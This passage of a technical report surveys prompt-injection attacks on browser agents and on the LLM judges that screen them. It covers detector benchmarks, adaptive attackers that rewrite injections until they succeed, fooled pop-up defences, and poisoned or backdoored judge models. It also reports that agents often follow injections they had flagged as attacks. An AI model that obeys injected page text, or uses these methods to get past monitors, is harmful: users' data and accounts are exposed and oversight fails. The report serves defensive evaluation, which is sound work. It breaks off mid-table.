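The researchers compared the small text detector with 16 existing models on 18,350 test pages, half of which had been attacked. They gave the existing models the detection prompt from the first BrowseSafe. The table shows results for OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the detector. Each cell gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, followed by the false-positive rate.

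| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32% | 91.30 / 15.10% | 91.55 / 13.82% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03% | 84.89 / 3.77% | 84.44 / 4.84% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35% | 93.26 / 7.40% | 92.98 / 5.77% |

Astra had the best F1 of the existing models in all three formats, but it flagged about one clean page in seven. Opus 5.5 flagged far fewer clean pages but missed more attacks. The small detector clearly beat both on HTML. On Markdown and the accessibility tree, which many agents work from, it led Astra by only one or two points and raised more false alarms than Opus 5.5. A stricter threshold cut the small detector's false positive rate to 0.88% on Markdown and 1.24% on the tree, but lowered its F1 to between 90 and 91.

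Screening 1,000 pages with the small detector costs about $0.18 on a rented graphics processor. According to Chen and colleagues, the frontier models cost $18.95 to $180.61 at list prices, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much.

The small detector had one advantage in this comparison, because it was the only model trained on this collection. The others got a general prompt, and most had to answer yes or no, so the researchers couldn't adjust the sensitivity of those models. Zhang and colleagues had made the same point about the first BrowseSafe, writing that most of the models they compared would match or beat their detector if fine-tuned on its training data.

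Some models also refused to answer on certain pages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. Counting these refusals as warnings raises its false-positive rate to 23.57%, from 6.53% on the pages it answered.

On screenshots, the small detector reached an F1 of 93.32 with 6.08% false positives. The best of four existing models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached an F1 of 78.70 with 28.08% false positives. The researchers didn't test Astra or Opus 5.5 on screenshots.

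### One attacked page in a thousand

Half of the test pages contain an injection, a far higher share than a browser agent would encounter. Suppose instead that an agent reads 100,000 HTML pages, 100 of which contain an injection.

Because the test set is evenly split between attacked and clean pages, a detector's accuracy is the average of its detection rate (the share of attacked pages it flags) and the share of clean pages it lets through. The detection rate is therefore 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate. Astra's published accuracy on HTML is 91.10% and its false-positive rate is 14.3%, so its detection rate is 2 × 0.911 − 1 + 0.143, or about 96.5%.

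| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97 | about 14,300 | 148 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80 | about 4,000 | 50 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98 | about 1,350 | 14 |

The detection rate for Opus 5.5 is approximate because the model gave no valid answer for about one page in twenty, mostly due to refusals.

At these rates, an agent that reads 100 pages a day would encounter a real attack about every ten days. The small detector would raise one or two false alarms a day, and Astra would raise 14. Blocking every flagged page would regularly stop harmless tasks, and asking the user each time would risk approval fatigue, where users approve requests without checking them.

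Perplexity's own classifier seems to have had the same problem. Even if all 58,036 pages that passed the models' vote had come from its flags, the vote would have rejected about nine in ten of the pages it flagged. (Some of the rejected pages may have contained real injections, and Perplexity may have made the classifier oversensitive on purpose.)

A rate of one attacked page in a thousand is probably too high for the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and were left with 9,676 pages, fewer than one in 100,000. At that rate, the small detector would raise about 1,350 false alarms for each attack it caught. But keyword searches miss unusual wording, and a public archive leaves out inboxes and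 other signed-in pages, so the rate for an agent's user could be higher. Chen and colleagues don't say how many pages the deployed agent read in total, so the rate can't be estimated directly from their results.

### Limits of the collection

The new part of BrowseSafe++ contains only injections that the existing classifier flagged or that matched one of the text patterns, and that most of the six model judgements then confirmed. Attacks that all of these checks missed are not in the benchmark, so detectors lose no points for missing them.

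The collection therefore contains few subtle attacks. Chen and colleagues class 37,095 of the 38,675 injections as explicit and only 398 as stealthy, meaning the text blends in with the page. Models in the first BrowseSafe study averaged 84.9% accuracy on explicit injections and 74.6% on stealthy ones. Zenity's calendar invitation and Miggo's request for a summary of meetings succeeded in large part because they sounded like part of the user's task. A high score on BrowseSafe++ is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch attacks like those.

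The labels have a similar weakness. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that decided which pages counted as attacked, and it was also one of the models tested. The other two came from the same companies as several of the models tested. This overlap probably raises these models' detection rates a little. The labelling models also had to infer each writer's intention from the text. A shared document of useful prompts might look like an attempt to give the agent a new role, which is the most common attack type in the collection.

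Almost all the clean pages are copies of pages on which someone had planted an injection or something that resembled one, so the false-positive rate on ordinary pages such as train timetables and recipes may well differ. The rate also depends on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 helped check the pairs before they entered the benchmark, and a clean copy was kept only if it was judged harmless. Under the detection prompt, the same model flagged 25% of the clean HTML pages.

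The small detector's score is the hardest to generalise from, because its training and test pages went through the same process and near copies may be in both sets. In the web data that Khodayari and colleagues collected, 54 templates account for 95% of all injections. A fairer test would train a detector on injections seen before some date and test it on later ones. BrowseSafe++ records the necessary dates and has new combinations of attack type, placement and goal in every quarter of 2026, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

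Pairing also does not stop a detector from relying on any traces left in the markup when the researchers inserted each injection into a rewritten page. Such traces would appear only in attacked copies. They might partly explain why the small detector does so much better on HTML than on the other formats, although HTML also contains real clues, such as code that hides text.

Perplexity makes the browser that the detector would protect, so it benefits from a good result. But its researchers published the figures in the rest of this section, and several of those are unflattering to their detector.

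### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Chen and colleagues also tested whether models that are good at spotting injections ignore them. They had 15 of the models carry out the tasks on the attacked pages, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each model had followed the injection. They then compared the outcome with the model's answer in the separate detection test.

The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of those, or 74.15%, the same model had flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it.

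That percentage is easy to misread because strong models flag nearly all attacked pages. Most of the injections they follow would therefore be on flagged pages even if recognising an attack had no effect on behaviour. Comparing two models that detect attacks about equally well is more informative. On Markdown pages, Astra and Sonnet 5 both flagged at least 96% of the attacks, by the same calculation as before, but Astra flagged and then followed the injection on 1.59% of pages and Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74%. Opus 5.5, at 15.83%, was closer to Sonnet 5.

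To make models likely to follow the injected instructions, the test told each one to finish every step without pausing for confirmation. The judge also counted any movement towards the attacker's request as following it, even a change of tone or a tool call that did nothing. The figures therefore overestimate harm, but they show that a detection score can't replace testing the agent on tasks.

One explanation is that the model only has to look for an attack in the first test, whereas in the second it has to complete a task, and the injection is one of many pieces of text that might be relevant. A separate check before the agent reads the page could use the model's ability to spot attacks, provided that the attacker can't also deceive the check.

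### What people plant on websites

Khodayari and colleagues attribute 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl data to the website operators themselves. Many seem meant to disrupt or identify visiting bots, or to keep them from using the site's content, rather than to steal anything. The most common template is an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Only 1.8% of the injections came from comments and other user posts, the route the burglar took in Ana's case.

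The researchers also tested the injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of trials when they received plain text. When the format preserved the structure of the page, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google searched several monthly snapshots of the same archive and published its findings in April 2026. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quoted injections as examples. The rest included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were malicious injections that tried to steal data or delete files. These were crude, and Google did not find significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no counts, so the increase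 may be only a few pages.

Security companies that look for criminals have found more serious attempts. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had seen of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer, which is an attack on an LLM judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by Zscaler. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first raised their pages' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

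About 31% of the injections in BrowseSafe++ are in shared documents, emails or other messages, which a public archive mostly can't reach. These are closer to the attacks on Comet and Gemini, although one can't tell from the collection how many of the writers meant harm.

### Revising an injection up to 64 times

Fixed injections rarely achieve their full aim against current agents. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 1,024 tasks from the benchmark, and the original injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of them. The researchers then used a system called BrowseSafe-Adapt to imitate an attacker who learns from failure:

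1. The system inserts an injection into the page, starting with the original, and runs the agent in a closed test environment.
2. A verifier checks the agent's answer and any changes it made, such as a message sent, against a goal fixed in advance.
3. If the attack failed, one model analyses why and another writes a new version. It can change the wording, format or position of the injection but nothing else on the page.
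4. The environment returns to its starting state, and the next attempt begins. The search ends at the first success or after 64 attempts.

The system records its attempts by strategy so that it doesn't get stuck refining a single idea. Revision raised the share of tasks where the attack succeeded to between 30.66% and 95.41%, depending on the model. The table's last two columns separate goals that concern only the agent's answer from goals that require the agent to change something.

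| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | Answer only | Changes something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
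| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The first column barely predicts the second. The original injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but revised ones beat it on about two-thirds of the tasks. Sonnet 5 followed flagged injections ten times as often as GPT-5.5 in the earlier test, but it was the hardest to defeat in this one, which counted an attack as successful only if it completed its goal.

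These rates are for an attacker who knows the user's exact task and learns after each failure which part of the goal was missing. Someone who practises on a private copy of a browser, as Zenity Labs did, can get much of that feedback but still has to guess what the victim will ask for. The researchers didn't run these attacks on Astra or Opus 5.5.

They tested their own detector by placing it in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where it checked the Markdown version of each page and replaced flagged pages with a notice. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. After eight attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 60.35% of tasks with the detector and 78.91% without it. After 64 attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 84.18% with it and 93.55% without it.

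The detector therefore slowed the attacker down, which helps if a vendor can notice the repeated attempts. But it also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 used a page that the detector had let through. The attacker didn't need access to the detector's scores, because the agent's behaviour gave enough feedback to find wording that passed. A user would have had little chance of noticing, because in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

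## Language models as security judges

BrowseSafe-Guard takes only a page as input, so it can't check whether opening an inbox has anything to do with the user's request. An LLM judge can, if the harness also gives it the request and the proposed action. But the judge is a language model too, so adding one gives the attacker another model to mislead.

Suppose Ana's browser has such a judge. Before each step, the harness sends the judge her question about parking, the page of reviews and the action the agent has chosen. The judge outputs "allow" or "block", and the harness carries out the action only if the output is "allow". When the agent tries to open Ana's email, the judge should output "block".

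### Weak points in the pipeline

Because the judge reads the reviews too, the burglar can write one sentence for the agent and another for the judge. The sentence for the judge can be a false explanation of the step, like the one that misled Comet, rather than an order.

The judge may also share the agent's weaknesses. Suppose the agent obeys 50 of every 1,000 injections and the judge misses 10% of all injections. If the two fail independently, the judge misses five of those 50, and only those five get through. If the judge's misses include every injection the agent obeys, all 50 get through, the same number as without a judge.

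The judge has the same overall miss rate in both cases, but the protection it adds depends on how often it misses the injections that the agent obeys. A developer can't measure that by testing the judge alone. The two models' failures probably don't overlap completely, since the models that Chen and colleagues tested had flagged 74.15% of the injections they went on to follow. But those injections were fixed, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps searching until some text gets past both models.

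Another weakness comes from reducing the judge's assessment to one word. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, write the decision of a yes-or-no judge as

F = z_no − z_yes

where z_no and z_yes are the scores that the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as its next word. If "No" means block, the judge blocks whenever F is above zero. Counting only these two words, the probability of "Yes" is 1 / (1 + eᶠ). That is about 12% when F is 2 and about 48% when F is 0.1. The harness receives the same "No" in both cases, although a tiny change in the page could reverse the second. A developer could send such narrow verdicts to the user, at the cost of more prompts.

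Judges often explain their verdicts, which helps developers find errors. The explanations also help an attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the browser, because they can reveal which part of the text looked suspicious. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey by Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Liu and colleagues used an LLM judge to refine poisoned examples for models that control robots. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the judge but only 20% to 25% of the time without it, which suggests how much a judge's feedback can help an attacker. A developer can keep the explanations in a private log, but an attacker can still learn from the verdicts alone.

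False alarms weaken a judge more slowly. An operator who receives complaints about them may raise the threshold for blocking or add exceptions to the judge's instructions, and it can be hard to notice when these changes go too far. According to the survey, Ding and colleagues searched for small edits to a judge's written criteria that would distort its decisions. The edits cut its accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%, yet it still did well on the benchmark used to check it, and independent evaluators preferred the edited criteria. An operator trying to reduce complaints could make a similar change by accident.

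### Attacks during training and attacks in use

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works and selected 45, of which only eight study attacks on judges. They group these attacks by whether they happen during the judge's training or setup, or while it is in use.

Ding's edited criteria belong to the first group, as does poisoned training data. Tong and colleagues found that poisoning 1% of a judge's training data could roughly triple the score it gave to an attacker's model. They also built safety filters with a hidden trigger that made them pass toxic content as safe more than 80% of the time. Most such attacks need access that someone posting a review doesn't have. The exception is planting text on the web for a developer to collect as training data, which raised scores by 20%.

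Attacks on a judge in use are closer to Ana's problem. Some are injections in the text that the judge assesses. Others make surface changes that leave the text readable to people but alter how the model splits it into tokens. Wei and colleagues tried such changes on ten judges that screen for harmful content, which makes theirs one of the few experiments close to security screening. Detection fell by 12% on average, but one judge's detection rate dropped from 71.9% to 3.5%, so the average is a poor guide to how the judge a developer has chosen will perform.

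### Experiments on judges that grade answers

Most of the controlled experiments use judges that grade essays, code or answers to questions, which is a different task from security screening. An injection against a browser must both fool the judge and work on the agent, so success rates from grading experiments, where fooling the judge is enough, may overstate the danger to a browser.

However, Raina and colleagues, also covered in the survey, found that judges were much easier to fool when they scored one text on its own than when they compared two. This suggests that a judge that allows or blocks a single action may be easier to fool, because it has nothing to compare the action with.

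Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four kinds of attack on five judges, using 50 prompts for each combination of judge, task and attack. They counted an attack as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the outcome of a comparison. The most successful attack, which revised its text in response to the judge's output, worked 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. According to the survey, average success rates were 50% to 68% for the open models and 27% to 44% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old models. The measure is looser than a security test, since a score can move by two points without crossing the line between "block" and "allow".

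A second experiment had better controls. In *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks*, Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot (2025) gave two small judge models pairs of answers and added text to one answer in each pair. The table shows how often the judge switched its verdict to that answer.

| Text added to the answer | Qwen2.5-3B | Falcon3-3B |
|---|---|---|
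| Random text | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Text from successful attacks, shuffled | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Handwritten plea to choose the answer | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Text optimised to improve the judge's stated reasons | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| JudgeDeceiver, an earlier attack | 22.8% | 24.1% |
| Text optimised to change the verdict | 31.2% | 32.4% |

The first two rows show that extra text alone did not confuse the judges. The fourth row shows that an attacker can influence a judge's reasons as well as its verdict, so a person who checks the decision by reading the explanation may find a sensible argument for the wrong answer.

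The attacks in the last row used the model's internal scores for possible next words. An attacker can read these scores if he runs the model on his own computer, but commercial products usually don't provide them.

JudgeDeceiver's success rate depends heavily on the test set-up. Its developers, Shi and colleagues, reported averages of 89% to 99% on four open models, about four times what Maloyan and colleagues later measured. The later test used different judges and didn't tailor the attack text to each question, which may explain some of the gap.

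In March 2026, Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* claimed an even higher success rate, 99%, in getting past AI judges used for security. It said that adversarial training could reduce that rate to near zero.

The research paper on the same tool reports narrower results. Li and colleagues tested judges that mark answers to maths and reasoning problems; they did not try to bypass a safety filter. They searched for short, ordinary-looking strings that made a judge accept a wrong answer. For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and problem set, at least one string in the collection worked on more than 90% of the wrong answers. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%.

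In that test, the string replaced the whole answer. When Li and colleagues left the wrong answer in place and added the string to the end, the attack's success rate fell to 58.1% on one specialised judge, 27.5% on a small Llama model and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma models. It never worked on two other specialised judges. The second test is a better guide to attacks on web pages, because the judge still sees the rest of the text and the suspicious action.

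Judges in commercial use have similar problems. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences, and also examined a judge on Alibaba's cloud platform. Known attacks failed against the platform's own protections, but a combination of techniques raised the average score from about 1.5 to more than 6, according to the survey. Rewording a judge's instructions changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a developer who rewrites a judge's prompt should test it again.

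### GovTech's judge for public chatbots

A judge can still be worth having if it catches attacks that are missed by detectors that use less computing power. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) make this case in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, using a system that protects public service chatbots in Singapore. They work for GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and needed a judge fast enough to check each message while the user waits.

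Their judge doesn't answer yes or no straight away. Its instructions take it through these steps:

1. It reads the whole conversation and sets aside any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel or a research project.
2. It sorts the underlying request into a category, such as an ordinary work instruction, a question about safety or an attempt to remove the chatbot's restrictions.
3. It rates the possible harm and gives a draft verdict.
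4. It argues against its draft. If it has flagged the message, it has to consider whether the user might only be giving a firm but harmless instruction.
5. It gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence.

Code converts the model's verdict and stated confidence into a score from 0, for a confident "safe", to 1, for a confident "attack". The tests used a threshold of 0.5, which an operator can change. The score keeps some of the information that a yes or no would lose, but it depends on the confidence the model reports.

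Le and colleagues tested the judge on 929 prompts. They picked 770 harmless prompts from real chatbot traffic, including commands that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o had written and refined against the chatbots. The counts in the table were calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Detector | Seconds per prompt | Attacks caught, out of 159 | Harmless prompts flagged, out of 770 |
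|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's small classifier | 0.04 | 63 | 133 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.53 | 117 | 15 |
| Judge using Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 1.52 | 138 | 30 |
| Judge using Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 | 146 | 37 |
| Judge using GPT-5 mini | 2.67 | 132 | 15 |
| Judge using GPT-5.1 | 4.04 | 125 | 3 |
| Judge using Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.88 | 142 | 28 |

The judge did much better than the small classifier. It also had an advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard, a model OpenAI trained to apply safety policies. With GPT-5 mini, the judge caught 15 more attacks for the same number of false alarms, but took five times as long. GovTech uses the version with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is among the fastest and has a false-positive rate of about 4%.

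The claim that the judge beats Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails needs checking. The published figures imply that Amazon's product flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts and only 59 of the 159 attacks. Swapping the detector's two labels would produce this pattern.

The step-by-step format seems to have contributed to the result. Le and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's guardrail prompt, which asks for a direct verdict, and their format had a higher F1 score on every model they tried. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning mode as well lowered the score on every model.

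These results don't transfer directly to a browser agent. The test used messages that people type into a chatbot, whereas Ana's judge has to find an instruction inside a page she didn't write. GPT-4o also refined the attacks against the chatbots, not against the judge, so the test didn't include attackers who adapt to the judge. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

The judge's answers also varied slightly between runs on identical input, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Le and colleagues treat this variation as a source of measurement error, but it also means that an injection blocked once might pass on a second try.

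The delay matters more in a browser than in a chatbot. If an agent took 20 steps to finish a task and the judge checked each one in turn, the Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite version would add about 30 seconds and the GPT-5.1 version about 80. A developer could reserve the judge for risky steps, such as opening a new site or submitting a form, but other code would then have to identify those steps.

### Evidence for the proposed remedies

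Developers can reduce shared weaknesses by using different models for the judge and the agent, but attacks often work on more than one model. Maloyan and Namiot found that 50.5% to 62.6% of the attacks that worked on one judge also worked on another with a different architecture. JudgeDeceiver's texts, optimised on a small Llama model, succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4.

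If attacks transferred from Ana's agent to a different judge at the rate Maloyan and Namiot measured, between 2.5% and 3.1% of injections would get through, which is below 5% but well above 0.5%. This estimate is rough because they measured transfer between graders, not from an agent to a judge.

Adversarial training, in which a developer collects successful attacks and trains the judge to reject them, has had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried it on Omni-Judge, a specialised maths judge built on a Llama model. The attack success rate fell from 99.1% to zero with familiar strings, but rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%, with strings found on other families of models. The training set had contained too many examples of a few types of string.

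Giving each of nine types equal weight in training cut the attack success rate on unfamiliar strings to 10%, and the rate stayed near 12% on 3,954 newly found strings. On a larger Qwen judge, the simpler training alone reduced the success rate on unfamiliar strings from 98.3% to 0.4%. A vendor that reports near-zero attack success after adversarial training should therefore say whether the test attacks resembled those used in training.

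Li and colleagues also looked at a simpler measure, removing text that imitates the model's formatting or the structure of its prompt. When they excluded all such strings, success on Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. On the Qwen judge it fell only to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked as attacks.

A committee of judges was the most effective defence that Maloyan and Namiot tested. Attackers evaded individual defences, such as filters for known phrases, 32% to 67% of the time. A vote among seven different models reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 19%, but it requires seven model calls for every step.

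GovTech's results are less encouraging. Le and colleagues combined judges by taking a weighted average of their scores. The best group of three reached an F1 of 0.901, compared with 0.880 for GPT-5.1 alone. Many pairs did worse than their better member, and every group of four did worse than the best group of three drawn from it. The two studies measured different things, because GovTech's attacks were fixed and its score also counted false alarms. A committee may barely improve accuracy on ordinary traffic but still make it harder for an attacker to find one text that fools most of its members.

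If three judges each independently flag 4% of harmless steps, a harness that blocks a step when any judge objects will block about 11.5% of harmless steps. A majority vote avoids most of these false alarms, but an attacker then has to fool only two judges instead of all three.

The remaining proposal is to withhold untrusted text, such as the reviews, from the judge. Google built the separate judge for Chrome's agent this way. The grading experiments can't show how well this works, because a grader has to read the answer it marks, so the experiments' success rates don't apply to a judge that never sees the page.

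Some of the attacker's words may still reach the judge through the action itself, for example in a web address or in text the agent is about to type. The harness can remove these too and pass on only the site's name and the type of action. But if the burglar had told Ana's agent to post the door code as a public comment on the rental site, the judge's input would show only that the agent was about to post a comment there, not that the comment contained the code.

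## Web-agent defences tested against an attacker who adapts

A defence can score well on a fixed set of attacks because none of them were designed to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) instead tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks adapted to each one. The attackers repeatedly proposed texts, scored the system's responses, and kept and revised the best candidates. Some of the attacks came from automated methods, and the rest came from more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes.

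Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from a standard set succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Three of four detectors missed more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. In a direct comparison on selected scenarios, automated search succeeded on 69% of them, and the human attackers collectively succeeded on all of them.

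The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already argued for adaptive tests in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks written for a particular model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. But the breadth of Nasr and colleagues' result made adaptive testing the standard that later benchmarks cite.

### A pop-up that hides where its button leads

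In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Utah, a different group from the one behind BrowseSafe, applied this kind of testing to defences that inspect screenshots or proposed actions. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, has 360 attack pages on mock versions of ten real websites, including Amazon, Booking and the BBC. Each page shows a screenshot of the real site with a pop-up on top, and the agent has a harmless task, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart.

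Of the six ordinary-looking pop-ups, two ask the visitor to pass a security check, two to sign in, and two to allow notifications or add a browser extension. Clicking the button has one of three outcomes: it starts a file download, opens a fake sign-in page, or opens a page that asks for a permission. Combining the six pop-ups, three outcomes and ten sites gives 180 pages, and the researchers built one set for each of two types of agent. A computer-use agent sees only a screenshot and clicks on coordinates, while a browser-use agent also gets a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields.

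The button's destination is in the page's HTML, but the screenshot shows only the label. Real sites also tell people that their session has expired, so a genuine notice and a false one can look identical. A defence that uses only the screenshot will therefore either block real sign-in prompts or let false ones through.

### The defences and the attacker

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence:

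- **Content detectors** look for an attack on the page. WARD, from Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, reads the screenshot and the HTML. Its developers trained it on about 177,000 samples and then against an attacker that kept revising its text, and they report nearly perfect recall. SnapGuard, from Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, reads only the screenshot. It flags images with unusually little variation in visual detail, and also looks for command-like phrases. Three simpler detectors completed the group.
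- **Checks on proposed actions** compare each step with the user's request. DeAction, from Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, quickly passes steps that clearly belong to the task. For the rest, a model looks for injected instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts the consequences and decides whether they serve the user. Ning and colleagues report that this cut attack success by over 90%.
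- **Warnings in the agent's prompt** tell it to ignore pop-ups or injected instructions. A variant called In-Context Defense instead gives the agent four examples of cautious reasoning.

The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to the model's internal numbers. The attacker is itself a language model. After each failed attempt, it receives the defence's and the agent's responses, then rewrites the pop-up's title, text or button label, or changes the background. It can't change the user's task or the button's destination. It gets ten attempts against each defence on each page, counting the original version.

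The researchers then ran the best version three more times and counted only those runs, so the results show how well a finished page works. BrowseSafe-Adapt, by contrast, counts a task as lost if any of up to 64 attempts succeeds.

AdaptiveVPI has three measures of how far an attack gets:

- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
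- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types into the false sign-in page or submits the permission form.

Engagement and compromise count only if they happen before the defence intervenes. Downloads start directly from the pop-up, so they count only towards compromise.

### Fixed and adapted attacks

The table shows compromise rates as a share of runs, with 540 runs behind each individual result.

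| Defence | Browser-use agent, fixed | Browser-use agent, adapted | Computer-use agent, fixed | Computer-use agent, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| WARD, larger version | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Simpler detectors | 89.3% | 94.3–95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9–96.9% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| Three prompt warnings | 89.4–93.7% | 94.8–97.4% | 96.5–98.7% | 98.7–99.3% |
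| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences tested, adapted attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 91.99% of runs and the computer-use agent in 91.87%. Fixed pages, which did not adapt, already succeeded in about 81% and 78% of runs, because most of the defences hardly worked against them. Adaptation made a large difference only where a defence had been stopping attacks.

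SnapGuard is the clearest case of a defence that did well on fixed pages but could be bypassed by an attacker who adapted. Its good result on the fixed pages was partly accidental, because browser-use screenshots had plain borders that pushed most pages below its threshold for visual detail. In one example, the attacker got past SnapGuard by putting a screenshot of the website behind the landing page's form.

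DeAction had blocked clicks on the notification and extension pop-ups because the clicks were unrelated to the user's task. The attacker rewrote such pop-ups so that clicking appeared to help with the user's search, much as Zenity's invitation misled Comet about how to accept a meeting. DeAction was most effective on pages asking for a permission, where adapted attacks compromised the browser-use agent in 43.3% of runs.

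The test may be unfair to DeAction. Zhang and colleagues ran DeAction on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, but Ning and colleagues had used larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The test also ended a run whenever DeAction blocked an action, whereas DeAction normally explains the problem to the agent and lets it try something else. But the small version's caution was not very useful, since it raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless browser-use runs.

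The prompt warnings gave no protection. In-Context Defense helped only the computer-use agent. On the fixed pages, its examples led that agent to dismiss the notification and extension pop-ups. On the adapted pages, the defence worked best against false sign-in pages, where the compromise rate was 46.7%, because its examples also show an agent refusing to enter credentials.

WARD's failure is the most surprising result, because Cao and colleagues had trained it against an adapting attacker. It stopped every attack when Zhang and colleagues tested it on browser-use agents with pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an older benchmark in which the pop-up text openly states the malicious task. But the ordinary-looking pop-ups got past it even before anyone had adapted them. Training against revised attacks apparently helped only with the kinds of attack that the training attacker produced. WARD is also built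 to read HTML, so a missing address can't fully explain its failure with the browser-use agent, and an address is little use to a detector that can't tell who owns the site.

### What counts as compromise

The criteria are easy to check, because code applies them to page addresses, the agent's actions and the mock sites' logs, without an LLM judge. But they can count an attack as successful when it did no harm. Typing any text into the fake sign-in page counts as compromise, so an agent that enters an invented username scores the same as one that gives away the user's password. A file request counts even if the download never finishes, and a downloaded program normally does nothing until someone opens it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't confirm that any credentials were disclosed, any authorisation succeeded or any download finished.

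The compromise rate is therefore better read as the share of runs in which the agent attempted the last step the attacker needed. Harm would also depend on what the agent knew and could do. An agent that doesn't have the user's password can't type it, and a password manager that fills in logins only on saved sites would not fill one in here.

Separating the three measures prevents some mistakes. On the VPI-Bench pop-ups, an undefended browser-use agent tried to follow the injection in 98.8% of runs but completed the attacker's goal in only 35.1%. A study that counted only attempts would have reported a success rate nearly three times as high. The measures also show when a defence acts. With SnapGuard on, the computer-use agent still reached the attacker's fixed landing pages in 76.7% of runs, but never interacted with them.

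### Other agents and a retrained detector

All these results come from agents running Qwen3-VL-8B. Without a defence, it followed the instructions on about nine in ten of the fixed pages. To see whether the attacks depended on that model, the researchers tested two other open models behind the same defences, using unchanged the adapted pages that had worked on Qwen3-VL-8B in at least two of three runs.

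| Model | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
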